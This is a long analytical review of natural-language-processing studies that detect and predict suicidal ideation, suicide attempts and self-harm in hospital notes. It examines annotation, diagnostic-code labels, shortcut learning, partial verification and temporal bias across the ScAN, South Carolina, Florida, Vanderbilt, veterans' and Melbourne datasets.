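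Attempts raise a similar issue. The word search found nearby historical markers for 67.8% of the 770 spans coded T14.91, and ConText found them for 50.4%. The intent is clear from the code's official title, "Suicide attempt, initial encounter", as listed by the Syndromic Surveillance Knowledge Repository, although Garg and colleagues describe these spans as having unspecified intent. The missing detail is more likely the method, as in a line that reads only "multiple past suicide attempts".

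The wording also varies by part of the record. In discharge summaries, 83.6% of spans are plain and unmodified, compared with 49.9% in sections on the history of the present illness. The word search doesn't fully explain this difference, because ConText alone found historical markers for 2.4% of the spans in discharge summaries and 16.2% in the history sections. If the difference affects accuracy, as Garg and colleagues predict, the same system would score higher on a test set made up mostly of discharge summaries than on one made up of history sections.

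Mai and colleagues tested their system on one type of note at a time. Discharge summaries alone gave a macro F1 score of 0.92, almost the same as all notes together, while nursing notes gave 0.77 and physician notes 0.47. These scores don't settle whether the system reads some types of note better than others, because it labels a stay neutral when it finds no sentence about an attempt. A type of note that many stays lack, or that seldom mentions attempts, will therefore get a low score however well the system handles the sentences in those notes.

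### One annotator

A single trained annotator labelled ScAN under a physician's supervision. The physician independently reviewed 330 of the 12,759 notes (2.6%), and where the two disagreed, the physician's label replaced the annotator's. Any similar errors in the other notes remained.

Most projects of this kind have two people label the same items and then measure their agreement. Suppose that two annotators decide whether each of 100 passages documents an attempt:

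| | B: attempt | B: no attempt | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A: attempt** | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| **A: no attempt** | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| **Total** | 16 | 84 | 100 |

They agree on 92 passages, but two people who labelled at random would also agree on many, because most passages get a "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator labeled 16% of the passages "attempt" at random, they would agree on about 73% of them (0.16 × 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.84). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.70. If half of the passages documented an attempt and the annotators still disagreed on eight, chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.84. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) warns that kappa can be low despite high observed agreement when one label dominates, and recommends publishing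 confidence intervals with it.

When Rawat and Yu applied ScAN's guideline to other records, they reported agreement between annotators only as percentages. Two annotators agreed on 97.76% of the passages from Pittsburgh and 93.97% of those from the US Veterans Health Administration. The second figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.87 if it measures agreement on whether a passage contains any evidence. If it measures agreement on the labels for attempts, where 87% of the veterans' passages are neutral, kappa is about 0.74. Both estimates assume that the annotators used each label as often as it occurs in the final dataset.

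These two collections also show how well ScANER works on text from elsewhere, labelled by other people. Without further training, its macro F1 score for finding evidence was 0.87 in Pittsburgh and 0.85 on the veterans' notes, slightly below its 0.88 on ScAN. The published ScAN score of 0.83 isn't comparable, because Mai and colleagues' breakdown lists it as the F1 score for evidence passages only, while the macro average also includes passages without evidence. The decline was larger for labelling attempts in single passages, from 0.63 on ScAN to 0.57 and 0.49. Accuracy on the veterans' notes was 0.81, less than the 0.87 that a system would get by calling every passage neutral.

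The test also somewhat favoured ScANER, because Rawat and Yu had selected the notes using phrases taken from ScAN. It was possible only because ScAN's creators had published their guideline and system along with the labels. Access to the notes requires training and a data use agreement, which is a burden, but research groups outside the United States could still work on the Boston records.

### Agreement is not a ceiling

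A system can score higher than the agreement between human annotators, though researchers often assume it cannot. If two annotators each mislabel 10% of the items, independently and with only two possible labels, they agree with each other on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfect system would agree with either of them on 90%.

Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), found 20 systems that had scored higher than the annotators' agreement. None of the papers claiming that agreement limits machine performance cited any evidence for it. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated annotators who labelled items partly at random. A model trained on 1,000 of these labels had an average F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 for the annotators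 against each other. The model scored higher because it consistently chose the more likely label, which the annotators did not always do.

Low agreement between annotators is still a reason to expect lower scores. Across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen examined, agreement and scores had a correlation of 0.51. Richie and colleagues also found that a model can score below the annotators' agreement if it lacks information that they used. A system that labels ScAN's sentences one by one lacks such information, because the annotator had seen the notes from the whole hospital stay.

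A single annotator can distort the measured accuracy in either direction. Random slips in the test labels make a good system look worse. A consistent habit, such as labelling most overdoses by heavy drinkers as unsure, can make it look better, because the system can learn the habit from the training notes and get credit for it on the test notes. The annotator could have measured the slips by relabelling a sample some weeks later, although *Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review, found that NLP researchers very rarely report such a check. Relabelling would not reveal a consistent habit. Detecting one requires a second person to label some of the same notes without seeing the first labels, and a few hundred notes would take far less work than all 12,759.

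## One method at two hospitals: detecting present self-harm and predicting future self-harm

Researchers who use diagnostic codes as labels can train a system without reading thousands of notes. Obeid and colleagues did this with records from the Medical University of South Carolina. They tested a convolutional and a recurrent neural network on detecting self-harm in notes from within 24 hours of the event and on predicting it from notes written one to six months earlier. The convolutional network had the higher AUC on both tasks. In *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* (2025), Bunnell, Tsalatsanis and colleagues repeated the study with the convolutional network, using records from the University of South Florida and Tampa General Hospital.

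### Patients, controls and the split by year

Both groups counted a patient as a case if the record had a code for intentional self-harm from a list published by the CDC. The list includes deliberate overdoses but not accidental ones. They counted each patient once, at the first such code in the study period. For detection, the researchers joined a patient's notes from around that time into one long text, so the unit of analysis was the patient. They truncated single notes to 800 words and the joined text to 8,000.

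The controls were patients with no self-harm code. South Carolina had 835 cases and 1,670 controls, and Florida had 1,538 cases and 3,012 controls. Both groups matched controls to cases by age, gender, race and ethnicity. Obeid and colleagues also matched the mix of note types in each record and the length of the notes, and Bunnell and colleagues matched the number of notes. Because controls had no self-harm event from which to date their notes, the Florida group used each control's most recent contact with the hospital.

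Both groups trained the network on earlier years and tested it on later ones. In South Carolina the test years were 2018 and 2019, and in Florida they were 2020 and 2021. Splitting the data by year is closer to real use than splitting it at random, because a hospital would train a system on old records and apply it to new ones. It doesn't test whether the system would work at another hospital.

### The network, step by step

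The convolutional network's design comes from Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, who used it on short texts such as single sentences from film reviews. Obeid, Weeda and colleagues (2019), in *Automated detection of altered mental status in emergency department clinical notes*, adapted it to find symptoms such as confusion and fainting. Both self-harm studies used nearly the same version:

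1. **Turn words into numbers.** Each word becomes a vector of 200 numbers.
2. **Apply the filters.** A filter is a set of weights that covers *h* neighbouring words, where *h* is 3, 4 or 5. At each position *i* in the text, it computes a response:

   cᵢ = f(w · xᵢ + b)

Here xᵢ is the *h* word vectors joined end to end, w is the filter's weights, b is a constant, and f replaces negative values with zero.
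3. **Keep the strongest response.** A text of *n* words gives *n* − *h* + 1 responses per filter, and the network keeps only the largest.
4. **Combine the results.** There are 200 filters of each width, so 600 numbers remain. A layer of 200 units computes weighted sums of them, and a final unit converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.
5. **Learn from errors.** During training, an algorithm compares this probability with the patient's code label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

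Suppose one filter responds strongly to phrases like "took an overdose". If such a phrase occurs anywhere in 8,000 words, the filter's result is high, whatever the rest of the text contains. This works well when a single sentence is enough to determine the answer, but badly for timing, because a filter five words wide can't connect "overdose" with a date at the start of the paragraph. A longer text also gives every filter more chances of a high response, so the network can detect a record's length even though length isn't an input.

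A network of this size has about 600,000 weights, not counting the word vectors. The South Carolina researchers trained it on data from 2,163 patients. To keep it from memorising these patients, they randomly set some of its internal values to zero during training and stopped when its error on a held-back part of the training data no longer fell.

### Results at the two hospitals

For each test, the table gives the results for the version of the network with the highest AUC. The patient counts in South Carolina's first two rows and Florida's second row are derived from the published figures.

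| Hospital | Test | Positive and negative patients | AUC | Precision | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina | Detection, against codes | 100 and 100 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| South Carolina | Detection, against chart review | 84 and 116 | 0.981 | 0.832 | 1.000 |
| South Carolina | Prediction, against codes | 106 and 106 | 0.882 | 0.863 | 0.694 |
| Florida | Detection, against codes | 380 and 696 | 0.987 | 0.928 | 0.953 |
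| Florida | Detection, against chart review | 163 and 237 | 0.956 | 0.942 | 0.877 |
| Florida | Prediction, against codes | 106 and 212 | 0.817 | 0.756 | 0.557 |

Detection is easy here because notes written within a day of self-harm often name it. In South Carolina, the words most overrepresented in these notes relative to the controls' notes were "suicide", "attempt" and "overdose". The self-harm code also comes largely from the same text. *Multi-site medical record review for validation of intentional self-harm coding* (Gabella, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that US coding rules rely on key terms in the clinician's documentation. Predicting the code from the notes therefore partly repeats the coder's work.

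Notes from months earlier contain weaker clues. The most overrepresented words were "disorder" and "si", short for suicidal ideation, followed by words such as "mood", "alcohol" and "cocaine". Many patients with such words in their notes never harm themselves, and the earlier notes may concern something else. *Deep neural networks show promise for predicting future self-harm* (Butler, 2020), an article from the South Carolina university, gives this as the reason prediction was less accurate.

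Precision is not comparable between rows with different ratios of cases to controls. In the Florida prediction test, the network flagged 59 of 106 cases and 19 of 212 controls, for a precision of 0.756. With one control per case, as in South Carolina, it would have flagged about 9.5 controls and had a precision of 0.86, the same as South Carolina's. The two results would still differ in sensitivity, which does not depend on the ratio.

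Bunnell and colleagues warn that their artificial ratio of cases to controls may have improved both the accuracy and the AUC, but plain accuracy would be higher with a realistic share of controls, because the network classified controls correctly more often than cases (91% against 56% in the prediction test). Precision would fall, since few of a hospital's patients have harmed themselves. The AUC depends on what kind of patients the controls are, but changing the number of similar controls doesn't systematically change it, because it compares one case with one control at a time.

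South Carolina's AUC of 0.999 was apparently calculated from 200 patients, although the test set had 342. The published accuracy of 98.5% has a confidence interval of 95.7% to 99.7%, which is consistent with 197 correct answers out of 200. With 342 patients, the interval would be narrower. In an earlier check on the 2012 to 2017 records, the same version of the network had an AUC of 0.984. Florida's AUC of 0.987 is therefore not clearly worse than the method's performance in South Carolina.

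For prediction, the AUC was 0.065 lower in Florida, but chance may explain some of the difference. Obeid and colleagues trained and tested the network 50 times and reported an interval of 0.871 to 0.891. This interval reflects how much the result varied between runs on the same 212 patients, but not the uncertainty from having so few patients. A standard approximation that includes that uncertainty gives roughly 0.84 to 0.93, which overlaps with Florida's published interval of 0.77 to 0.87.

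### What the codes get wrong

Reviewers in both studies read some of the detection notes and decided whether each documented self-harm during that visit. Suicidal ideation alone did not count. In South Carolina, reviewers confirmed 84 of 100 coded cases, so the codes had a precision of 0.84. Of the other 16 patients, 14 had past self-harm in their notes. In Florida, reviewers confirmed 161 of 200, for a precision of 0.80. Agreement between reviewers was very high, with a kappa of 0.96 in South Carolina and 0.99 in Florida.

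The South Carolina network repeated nearly all of the coding errors. The published scores are possible only if it flagged 99 of the 100 coded patients and 2 of the 100 controls. It flagged all 84 patients with confirmed self-harm, so the other 15 coded patients it flagged must have been among the 16 who were wrongly coded. Those 15 flags counted as correct when the network was scored against the codes, giving a specificity of 0.98, but as errors when the same output was scored against chart review, which lowered specificity to 0.85.

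Better labels might not have fixed all of this, because notes about past and present self-harm contain much the same phrases, and the filters cover only a few words at a time. Obeid and colleagues suggested training on separate labels for current and past self-harm, but this would have required people to review several hundred more charts.

Florida's chart-review figures are harder to interpret. Bunnell and colleagues report that the network correctly classified 5 of the 39 patients wrongly coded for self-harm, and they take this as a sign that it could be more precise than the codes. It must then have wrongly flagged the other 34. Even if it also found all 163 patients with confirmed self-harm, its precision would be at most 0.83, yet the published value is 0.942. The published precision, sensitivity and specificity together imply about equal numbers of positive and negative patients. The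 codes would give that split, but the chart review found 163 positive and 237 negative patients.

The researchers may have scored this test against something other than the final review labels, and the AUC of 0.956 could have the same problem. They also drew the 400 reviewed patients from the whole detection dataset, about three-quarters of which was training data. The South Carolina reviewers checked only patients from the test years, so the 0.981 is a more reliable estimate of accuracy against chart review.

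The precision of self-harm codes varies by location. Gabella and colleagues reviewed emergency visits in Colorado, in Massachusetts and at one Maryland hospital, and found a physician's diagnosis of self-harm in 90% to 97% of the coded records. They excluded patients who had died or been admitted to an inpatient medical ward. Their reviewers also looked for documentation that supported the code, and some of the Colorado records they included described self-harm that wasn't close in time to the visit. The South Carolina reviewers would probably have rejected some of those records.

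A self-harm code can be correct even if the patient did not attempt suicide. Among patients with a physician's diagnosis of self-harm, Gabella and colleagues classed 57% to 77% as suicidal, depending on the state. The rest had harmed themselves without wanting to die, or the record left their intent unclear. A network trained on these codes therefore learns to detect self-harm both with and without suicidal intent.

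### Why the codes seem to miss almost nothing

The codes' sensitivity was 1.00 in South Carolina and 0.99 in Florida, but half the patients in each sample had a code, so these figures can't describe a whole hospital. Reviewers in Florida found self-harm in 2 of 200 uncoded controls, or 1%. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a code and 100,000 without one, and the same rates apply. The codes would correctly identify 805 of the 1,000 coded patients and miss 1,000 uncoded ones, for a sensitivity of 45%. Two patients are far too few to establish the 1% rate, but even a low rate produces many missed cases when most patients have no code.

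Other evidence suggests that the codes miss many cases of self-harm. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records*, estimated that only 23% of US veterans with documented self-harm had a code for it (confidence interval 18% to 32%). They trained a model on codes for other conditions and procedures to estimate who else had harmed themselves, then corrected its estimates after reviewing 97 charts. Their estimate covers self-harm at any time in records that span years, so it doesn't apply directly to a single hospital visit.

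Some controls may have harmed themselves without receiving a code, which teaches the network that descriptions of self-harm can belong to a negative patient. This is probably rare with random controls. The more serious problem with missing codes, as with ScAN, is that the coded cases may be the easiest to recognise. Neither study tested the network on a large group of patients whose self-harm appeared only in the notes, although a hospital would need it most for these patients.

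### Shortcuts in the Florida data

A system can score well by using differences between cases and controls that have little to do with self-harm. In Florida's detection data, cases had an average of 11.6 notes each and controls had 1.98, even though the researchers had matched the groups on number of notes. They used nearest-neighbour matching, which picks the closest available control, however different that patient is. They may also have matched on a count from a longer period, since they had extracted up to 180 days of notes. The groups also differed in age and sex, despite the matching.

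The number of notes alone could probably separate the groups quite well. If notes per patient followed an exponential distribution in each group, ranking patients by their number of notes would give an AUC of 11.6 / (11.6 + 1.98), or about 0.85. This is a rough estimate because Bunnell and colleagues published only the averages, and it doesn't show that the network relied on the difference in note counts.

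The network may also have used the setting as a shortcut. Emergency department notes were the most common type for cases, while progress notes were the most common for controls. Bunnell and colleagues did not examine which words the network used, but they did examine which words were most important to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on the same notes. The top word was "ed", the usual abbreviation for emergency department, followed by "suicid", the stem of "suicide" and "suicidal". The next were "act", "ba" and "baker", which refer to the Baker Act, a Florida law that allows temporary detention for a mental health examination.

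These words help distinguish a patient in a crisis from someone at a routine appointment, but they are much less useful for identifying which patients in an emergency department have harmed themselves, since all of them are there and some are under a Baker Act hold for other reasons, such as psychosis. If a hospital used the system only in its emergency department, accuracy could be well below the published figures.

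Obeid and colleagues reduced two of these shortcuts. They matched cases and controls on note length and the mix of note types, so the network could rely less on the volume of text or on recognising emergency notes. The matching did not remove the difference between psychiatric patients and others. "Psychiatry" and "iop", a local abbreviation for the university's Institute of Psychiatry, were among the ten most overrepresented words in the cases' notes. The controls came from the general patient population, so the test included few people with a psychiatric crisis but no self-harm. Using controls with a level of risk similar to that of the cases would make the test harder.

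The AUC was still at least as high in South Carolina as in Florida, so the network could score above 0.98 without the extra shortcuts in the Florida data. Explicit mentions of suicide and overdose may have been enough at both hospitals. To find out, the Florida group could have retrained the network with properly matched note counts or tested it only on emergency department patients.

### Simpler algorithms on the same patients

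Bunnell and colleagues also tested two bag-of-words models, naïve Bayes and the random forest, on the same patients. Naïve Bayes treats each word as separate evidence for or against self-harm.

| Florida data | Naïve Bayes | Random forest | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection, AUC | 0.947 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Detection, F1 score | 0.861 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| Detection, errors among 1,076 patients | about 114 | about 58 | about 46 |
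| Prediction, AUC | 0.757 | 0.790 | 0.817 |

For detection, the network was significantly better than both, but it made only about 12 fewer errors than the random forest. Bunnell and colleagues expected networks to benefit from word order, for example in recognising "not suicidal". The small difference suggests word order mattered little in this test, perhaps because few controls had notes that discussed suicide. For prediction, the difference between the network and the random forest was not statistically significant.

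South Carolina's results on the 2012 to 2017 data were similar, with AUCs of 0.908 for naïve Bayes, 0.961 for a random forest and 0.988 for the best network. Starting with word vectors trained on hundreds of thousands of notes made training faster in South Carolina but didn't improve accuracy on the test set. In Florida, it barely changed the AUC.

The choice of task affected AUC much more than the choice of algorithm did. In Florida, replacing naïve Bayes with the network raised the detection AUC by 0.04, while switching from detection to prediction lowered the network's AUC by 0.17. In South Carolina, switching to prediction lowered the network's AUC by 0.12.

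### What the prediction test leaves out

The prediction test covers only patients who had notes from one to six months before the event. In South Carolina this was 586 of 835 cases (70%), but in Florida it was 593 of 1,883 (31%). The Florida network's sensitivity of 0.557 applies only to those patients. If the 31% share was the same in the test years, the network would have identified about 18% of all the patients who went on to have a self-harm code.

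Some of the predictions may also have been detections of earlier self-harm. The researchers dated each case from the first self-harm code, but the patient may have self-harmed before then. If the notes mentioned an earlier overdose that nobody had coded, the network could detect it, and the result would count as a correct prediction of the next episode. Past self-harm is a risk factor, so using it is legitimate, but a clinician who had read the notes would already know about it.

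In Florida, the controls had more notes this time, averaging 163.5 against 36.4 for the cases. The researchers cut each patient's text at 10,000 words, which reduced the difference, but a long record full of medical care could still have helped the network identify controls. In South Carolina, excluding patients without earlier notes left 586 cases and 751 controls, so the original matching may no longer have held for this task.

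The time window also introduces temporal bias, which Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) describe in *Temporal bias in case-control design*. Researchers who count back from a known event choose notes from a period when the patient is already close to it. A clinician can't do this because the event hasn't happened yet. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the effect by predicting childbirth from insurance claims. Models trained on records from three months before delivery did well on test patients chosen in the same way, but performed much worse when applied to everyone's January records to predict births during that year.

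Childbirth is an extreme example, since there is nothing to find before the pregnancy begins. The risk of self-harm probably changes less abruptly, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller. Neither group measured this loss, which would require choosing a date, running the network on every patient's recent notes and waiting to see who harmed themselves.

### A replicated method, not a transferred model

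Bunnell and colleagues trained a new network on Florida records and did not test either the Florida or the South Carolina network at the other site. They describe the approach as generalisable, but acknowledge that they wanted to move a trained model between sites and were prevented by limited funding and regulatory restrictions. The replication was not fully independent, since Brian Bunnell and Jihad Obeid worked on both studies.

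Retraining lets a network learn local habits, such as the use of "Baker Act" in Florida notes and "iop" in South Carolina notes. A network moved from one hospital to the other would lose the benefit of such terms and might misinterpret others. The two studies therefore support the claim that a hospital with its own coded records can build such a detector. In Butler's article, Obeid raised the separate question of whether a hospital could use one built elsewhere. He said a transferable model would save other institutions the expense of reviewing charts to check it.

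In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) externally validated another system. They trained a model on emergency triage notes from a Melbourne hospital and applied it unchanged at a regional hospital about 150 km away. Precision fell from 0.79 to 0.71 and sensitivity from 0.79 to 0.73, partly because self-poisoning appeared to be more common among the regional patients. The AUC was 0.99 at both hospitals.

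## Vanderbilt's search of 200 million notes: which patients are checked

The South Carolina and Florida studies tested their networks on coded patients and a limited number of controls. Bejan, Ripperger and colleagues (2022) searched the records of the entire hospital system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville for patients who had ever had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. The search, described in *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing*, covered more than 200 million notes on over 3.4 million patients, but people could check only a tiny part of what it found.

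### How the search ranks patients

1. **Find the search terms.** The researchers trained word2vec on 10 million notes and looked for the words with vectors closest to those of "suicide" and "suicidal". They repeated this with some of the words it found, such as "ideation" and "self-harm", and then wrote one query for ideation and one for attempts by hand. The queries include phrases without the word "suicide", such as "wanting to end his life".
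2. **Join the notes.** All of a patient's notes become one long document.
3. **Weight the terms.** The weight of term *i* for patient *j* is

   wᵢⱼ = tfᵢⱼ × log(N / dfᵢ)

Here tfᵢⱼ is how often the term occurs in the patient's notes, N is the number of patients, and dfᵢ is the number of patients whose notes contain the term.
4. **Rank the patients.** The system compares each patient's weights with the query's and puts the closest matches first.

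The logarithm gives rare terms more weight. With 3.4 million patients, a phrase found in 340 records counts twice as much per occurrence as one found in 34,000.

The search returned 187,047 patients for ideation and 52,738 for attempts. Half of the patients in the ideation list had at least one mention that was not negated, compared with 95% in the attempt list. Bejan and colleagues attribute the difference to screening for ideation, which produces many denials. Attempts are mostly mentioned when a patient is being treated for one, or for a condition that makes one more likely.

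### The 200 patients at the top

Two reviewers read the full records of the 200 highest-ranked patients in each list, and a clinician settled their disagreements. They did the same for 200 randomly chosen patients with a relevant ICD-10 code for each outcome. Some of the counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Patients reviewed | Confirmed ideation | Confirmed attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
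| Top 200 in the ranking | 197 of 200 (98.5%) | 193 of 200 (96.5%) |
| Those with a diagnostic code | 170 of 170 (100%) | 147 of 149 (98.7%) |
| Those without a code | 27 of 30 (90.0%) | 46 of 51 (90.2%) |
| Those with a mention that was not negated | 197 of 200 (98.5%) | 193 of 199 (97.0%) |
| Random patients with a code | 192 of 200 (96.0%) | 170 of 200 (85.0%) |

The paper's abstract gives an AUC of 98.6% for ideation (95% confidence interval 97.1% to 99.5%) and 97.3% for attempts (95.2% to 98.7%), but its methods and results sections describe the same numbers as areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The abstract must be wrong, because with only three non-cases among 200 patients, an AUPRC of 98.6% is possible only if the AUC is between about 40% and 70%. For attempts, with seven non-cases, the AUC would have to be between about 40% and 80%.

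The AUPRC of a random ordering is roughly the share of positives, which here was 98.5% for ideation and 96.5% for attempts. Within the top 200, the ranking was therefore hardly better than chance for ideation and only slightly better for attempts. It had little room to beat chance, because there were almost no non-cases to rank lower. The two AUPRCs are essentially precision and shouldn't be compared with AUCs from other studies.

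Negation handling made almost no difference at the top of Vanderbilt's ranking. It removed one patient from the attempt list, correctly, and nobody from the ideation list. Patients ranked this high usually have many mentions, and at least one is likely to be positive. Denials cause many errors in the South London tools, which classify single mentions.

Most of these patients could also have been found without reading any notes. Of the top 200 for ideation, 85% already had a diagnostic code for suicidality, compared with 12.9% of the whole list. The search added 27 confirmed patients for ideation and 46 for attempts that the codes had missed. Uncoded patients lower in the ranking are probably harder to identify. For comparison, *Identifying suicide documentation in clinical notes through zero-shot learning* (Workman et al., 2023) cites a study of pregnant women in which only 30% of the uncoded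 women flagged by NLP were true cases.

The reviewers checked a random sample of coded patients, so the 96% for ideation applies to coded patients in general. The 98.5% applies only to the best-matching 0.1% of the patients on the list, so the table doesn't show that the ranking is more precise than the codes.

### How partial verification hides missed cases

Partial verification is the problem that arises when people check only some of the patients, chosen according to the system's own output. Precision among the checked patients is still correct, but sensitivity is not, because nobody has counted the cases among the unchecked patients. Filtering notes by keyword before a test causes the same problem.

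A hypothetical hospital has 101,000 patients. Reviewers read the records of the 1,000 highest-ranked patients, and the system flags the top 500.

| | Cases | Non-cases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed and flagged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Reviewed and not flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Never reviewed | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Based on the reviewed patients alone, sensitivity appears to be 400 / 500, or 80%. But one in 200 of the unreviewed patients is also a case, which adds 500 missed cases and lowers the true sensitivity to 400 / 1,000, or 40%. Precision is 80% in both calculations.

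With patients in each row treated as tied, the AUC also changes, from 0.80 among the reviewed patients to 0.75 in the whole hospital. If none of the unreviewed patients were cases, the AUC for the whole hospital would be above 0.99. So an AUC from the reviewed group can be too high or too low, and the reviewed records alone aren't enough to tell which.

Reviewing a random sample of the other patients would remedy this, but it takes a lot of reading. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five cases, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 160 to 1,170 for the number of missed cases. Sensitivity could then be between 24% and 60%.

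Bejan and colleagues did not review such a sample. They acknowledge that their review gave less insight into precision lower in the ranking, and they did not estimate how many cases the search missed altogether.

### Weak supervision: labels without a reviewer

The researchers still wanted to know how far down the ranking they could go before precision fell below 90% or 80%. Reading thousands of records would have taken too long, so they used weak supervision, which replaces human labels with cheaper and less reliable ones:

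1. If a patient had a reviewed chart or a psychiatric form with yes-or-no answers about suicidality, they used that answer. They had compared ten forms with the charts, and all ten agreed.
2. For everyone else, they computed a probability of being a case:

   p = max(p_rank, p_ICD9, p_ICD10)

The first value falls from 1 at the top of the ranking to 0 at the bottom. The other two are the estimated precision of the old and new diagnostic codes, each set to 0 if the patient lacks that code. The researchers then labelled each patient a case at random, with probability p.

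They then scored the ranking against these labels. For the rows without codes, they used p_rank alone in step 2.

| Patients and labels | AUPRC, ideation | AUPRC, attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All retrieved patients, rank only | 55.2% | 44.5% |
| Patients with a mention that was not negated, rank only | 57.5% | 45.2% |
| The same patients, rank and codes | 62.2% | 54.1% |

Bejan and colleagues take the last row as evidence that combining NLP and codes works best. The test can't really establish this, because the ranking helped produce the labels it was scored against. Adding the codes also changed the labels but not the ranking. Since the formula takes the maximum, codes can only raise a patient's probability of being labelled a case. More cases mean a higher AUPRC even for a random ranking, so some of the increase would have appeared if the codes were useless.

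The psychiatric forms are a more independent check on the lists as a whole. Among patients on the ideation list who had a form, 4,484 had a positive answer and 4,308 had only negative ones, so 51% were cases. On the attempt list, 61% of patients with a form were cases. These patients were not a random sample, and patients who never got a form may be different, but 51% is still far below 98.5%.

With the weak labels, the researchers could take about 1,200 patients from the top of the ideation list with 90% precision. They then added patients confirmed by chart review or forms, and everyone with a relevant ICD-10 code, for a total of 22,218. The codes alone added 15,548 of these patients (70%), although the project was meant to make up for incomplete coding.

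If at least 90% of the 22,218 patients were true cases, Vanderbilt had at least 20,000 patients with a history of suicidal ideation. The top 200 included 197 confirmed cases, so its sensitivity was at most 1%. The full list of 187,047 patients must have a much higher sensitivity, but nobody knows how high, and perhaps half of the patients on it are not cases.

### From "ever" to "now"

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2022) suggested in its summary of the study that NLP could directly improve real-time prediction of suicide risk. That would require finding new events, but Bejan and colleagues tested only whether an event had ever occurred. They describe telling a new attempt from an old one as a challenging, unsolved problem, and suggest using note dates and the wording around each mention.

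The ranking is poorly suited to the task as it stands because it combines all of a patient's notes. A decade of notes about one old overdose can outweigh one note from this morning. Accuracy would probably be lower for current suicidality, just as the language model tested in Oxford did worse on recent self-harm.

In 2021, Cusick and colleagues addressed current suicidal ideation directly, also with weak supervision. They wrote keyword rules that used NegEx to discard denials, and trained models on labels from such rules instead of human labels. According to Workman and colleagues, the Cusick team's convolutional network had a precision of 0.81, a sensitivity of 0.83 and an AUC of 0.962. A network trained this way can learn the rules' consistent errors, such as counting "nil" as a positive mention, just as one trained on human labels can learn an annotator's habits. The notes came from psychiatric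 encounters, so the sensitivity does not show how many cases the network would miss in the rest of a hospital.

Workman and colleagues used diagnostic codes as easily obtained labels. They trained a network on US veterans' notes with codes for suicide attempts or self-harm, keeping only the positive examples that contained a chosen piece of text related to suicidality. The network then found suicidality in notes without such a code with 94% accuracy. That figure alone doesn't show how many uncoded cases the network missed.

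### Checking patients at every level of probability

Kumar and colleagues, who estimated that codes capture only 23% of veterans' documented self-harm, tried to measure the missed cases. Their model uses codes, not notes. It treats veterans without a self-harm code as a mix of cases and non-cases and estimates each one's probability of past self-harm.

The model's estimated share of cases among uncoded veterans is 1.65% if coded patients are assumed to be a random sample of everyone who has self-harmed. The estimate rises to 8.77% under the more realistic assumption that some kinds of self-harm are more likely to be coded than others.

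To check the higher estimate, the researchers reviewed the charts of 97 uncoded veterans, one from each one-point band of probability from 1% to 97%. Unlike the Vanderbilt reviewers, they also read the records of patients to whom the model gave a low probability. They found self-harm in 39 charts, while the model's probabilities summed to about 48. They then lowered all the probabilities by the same amount on the log-odds scale until they summed to 39, and applied this correction to all 1.3 million uncoded veterans. The estimated share fell to 6.18%, with a confidence interval from 4.1% to 8.74%.

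This is a much better basis for an estimate than the top of a ranking, but too few of the charts came from veterans with low probabilities. Since the average probability was 8.77%, at least 65% of uncoded veterans must have had a probability below 25%, yet only 24 of the 97 charts came from that group. The model predicted three cases of self-harm among those 24, and the reviewers unanimously found three and disagreed about four more. The model overestimated most clearly above 75%, where it predicted about 20 cases and the reviewers found at most 16.

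But the correction also lowered the low group's probabilities, to an expected two cases instead of three. It may therefore have been too large for most veterans, in which case the codes capture even less than 23%. A difference of one chart is too small to tell, and the best way to find out would be to review more charts from the low group.

On the 97 charts, the model's AUC was only 0.68. This figure doesn't describe its accuracy among all veterans either, because the sample was designed to include a far larger share of patients with medium and high probabilities than the population does.

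Each chart took between 25 minutes and two hours to review, because a veteran's combined notes often ran to more than 500,000 lines. Four reviewers searched each record with an agreed list of keywords. They overlooked or rejected the evidence in 17 of their 156 assessments of charts that the group finally judged positive, so a single reviewer would have missed about 11% of the documented cases. Some of the 17 were disagreements about definitions, such as whether punching a wall counts as self-harm.

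## Triage notes and maternity records: few positives among many patients

The Vanderbilt researchers could check only a few of the patients they searched, but a team in Melbourne labelled every record by hand. *Detection of self-harm and suicidal ideation in emergency department triage notes* (Rozova, Witt and colleagues, 2022) used 477,627 notes from emergency visits to the Royal Melbourne Hospital between 2012 and 2018, of which only 1.4% concerned self-harm. In a 2026 follow-up, which tested a newer version of the system at a regional hospital, Rozova and colleagues estimated that labelling took up to 20 person-hours per 1,000 notes. At that rate, the original set would have taken up to about 9,500 hours.

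The hospital's triage notes average about 130 characters and contain many misspellings and abbreviations. Annotators labelled a note positive only if the visit followed a current episode of self-harm, so past self-harm and suicidal ideation alone counted as negative. Notes with suicidal ideation made up another 1.5%.

### Results by model

In the 2022 study, machine learning did far better than keyword searches. The best model had an AUPRC of 0.87. It used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Negation detection made no difference, perhaps because triage nurses have little room to list what a patient denies.

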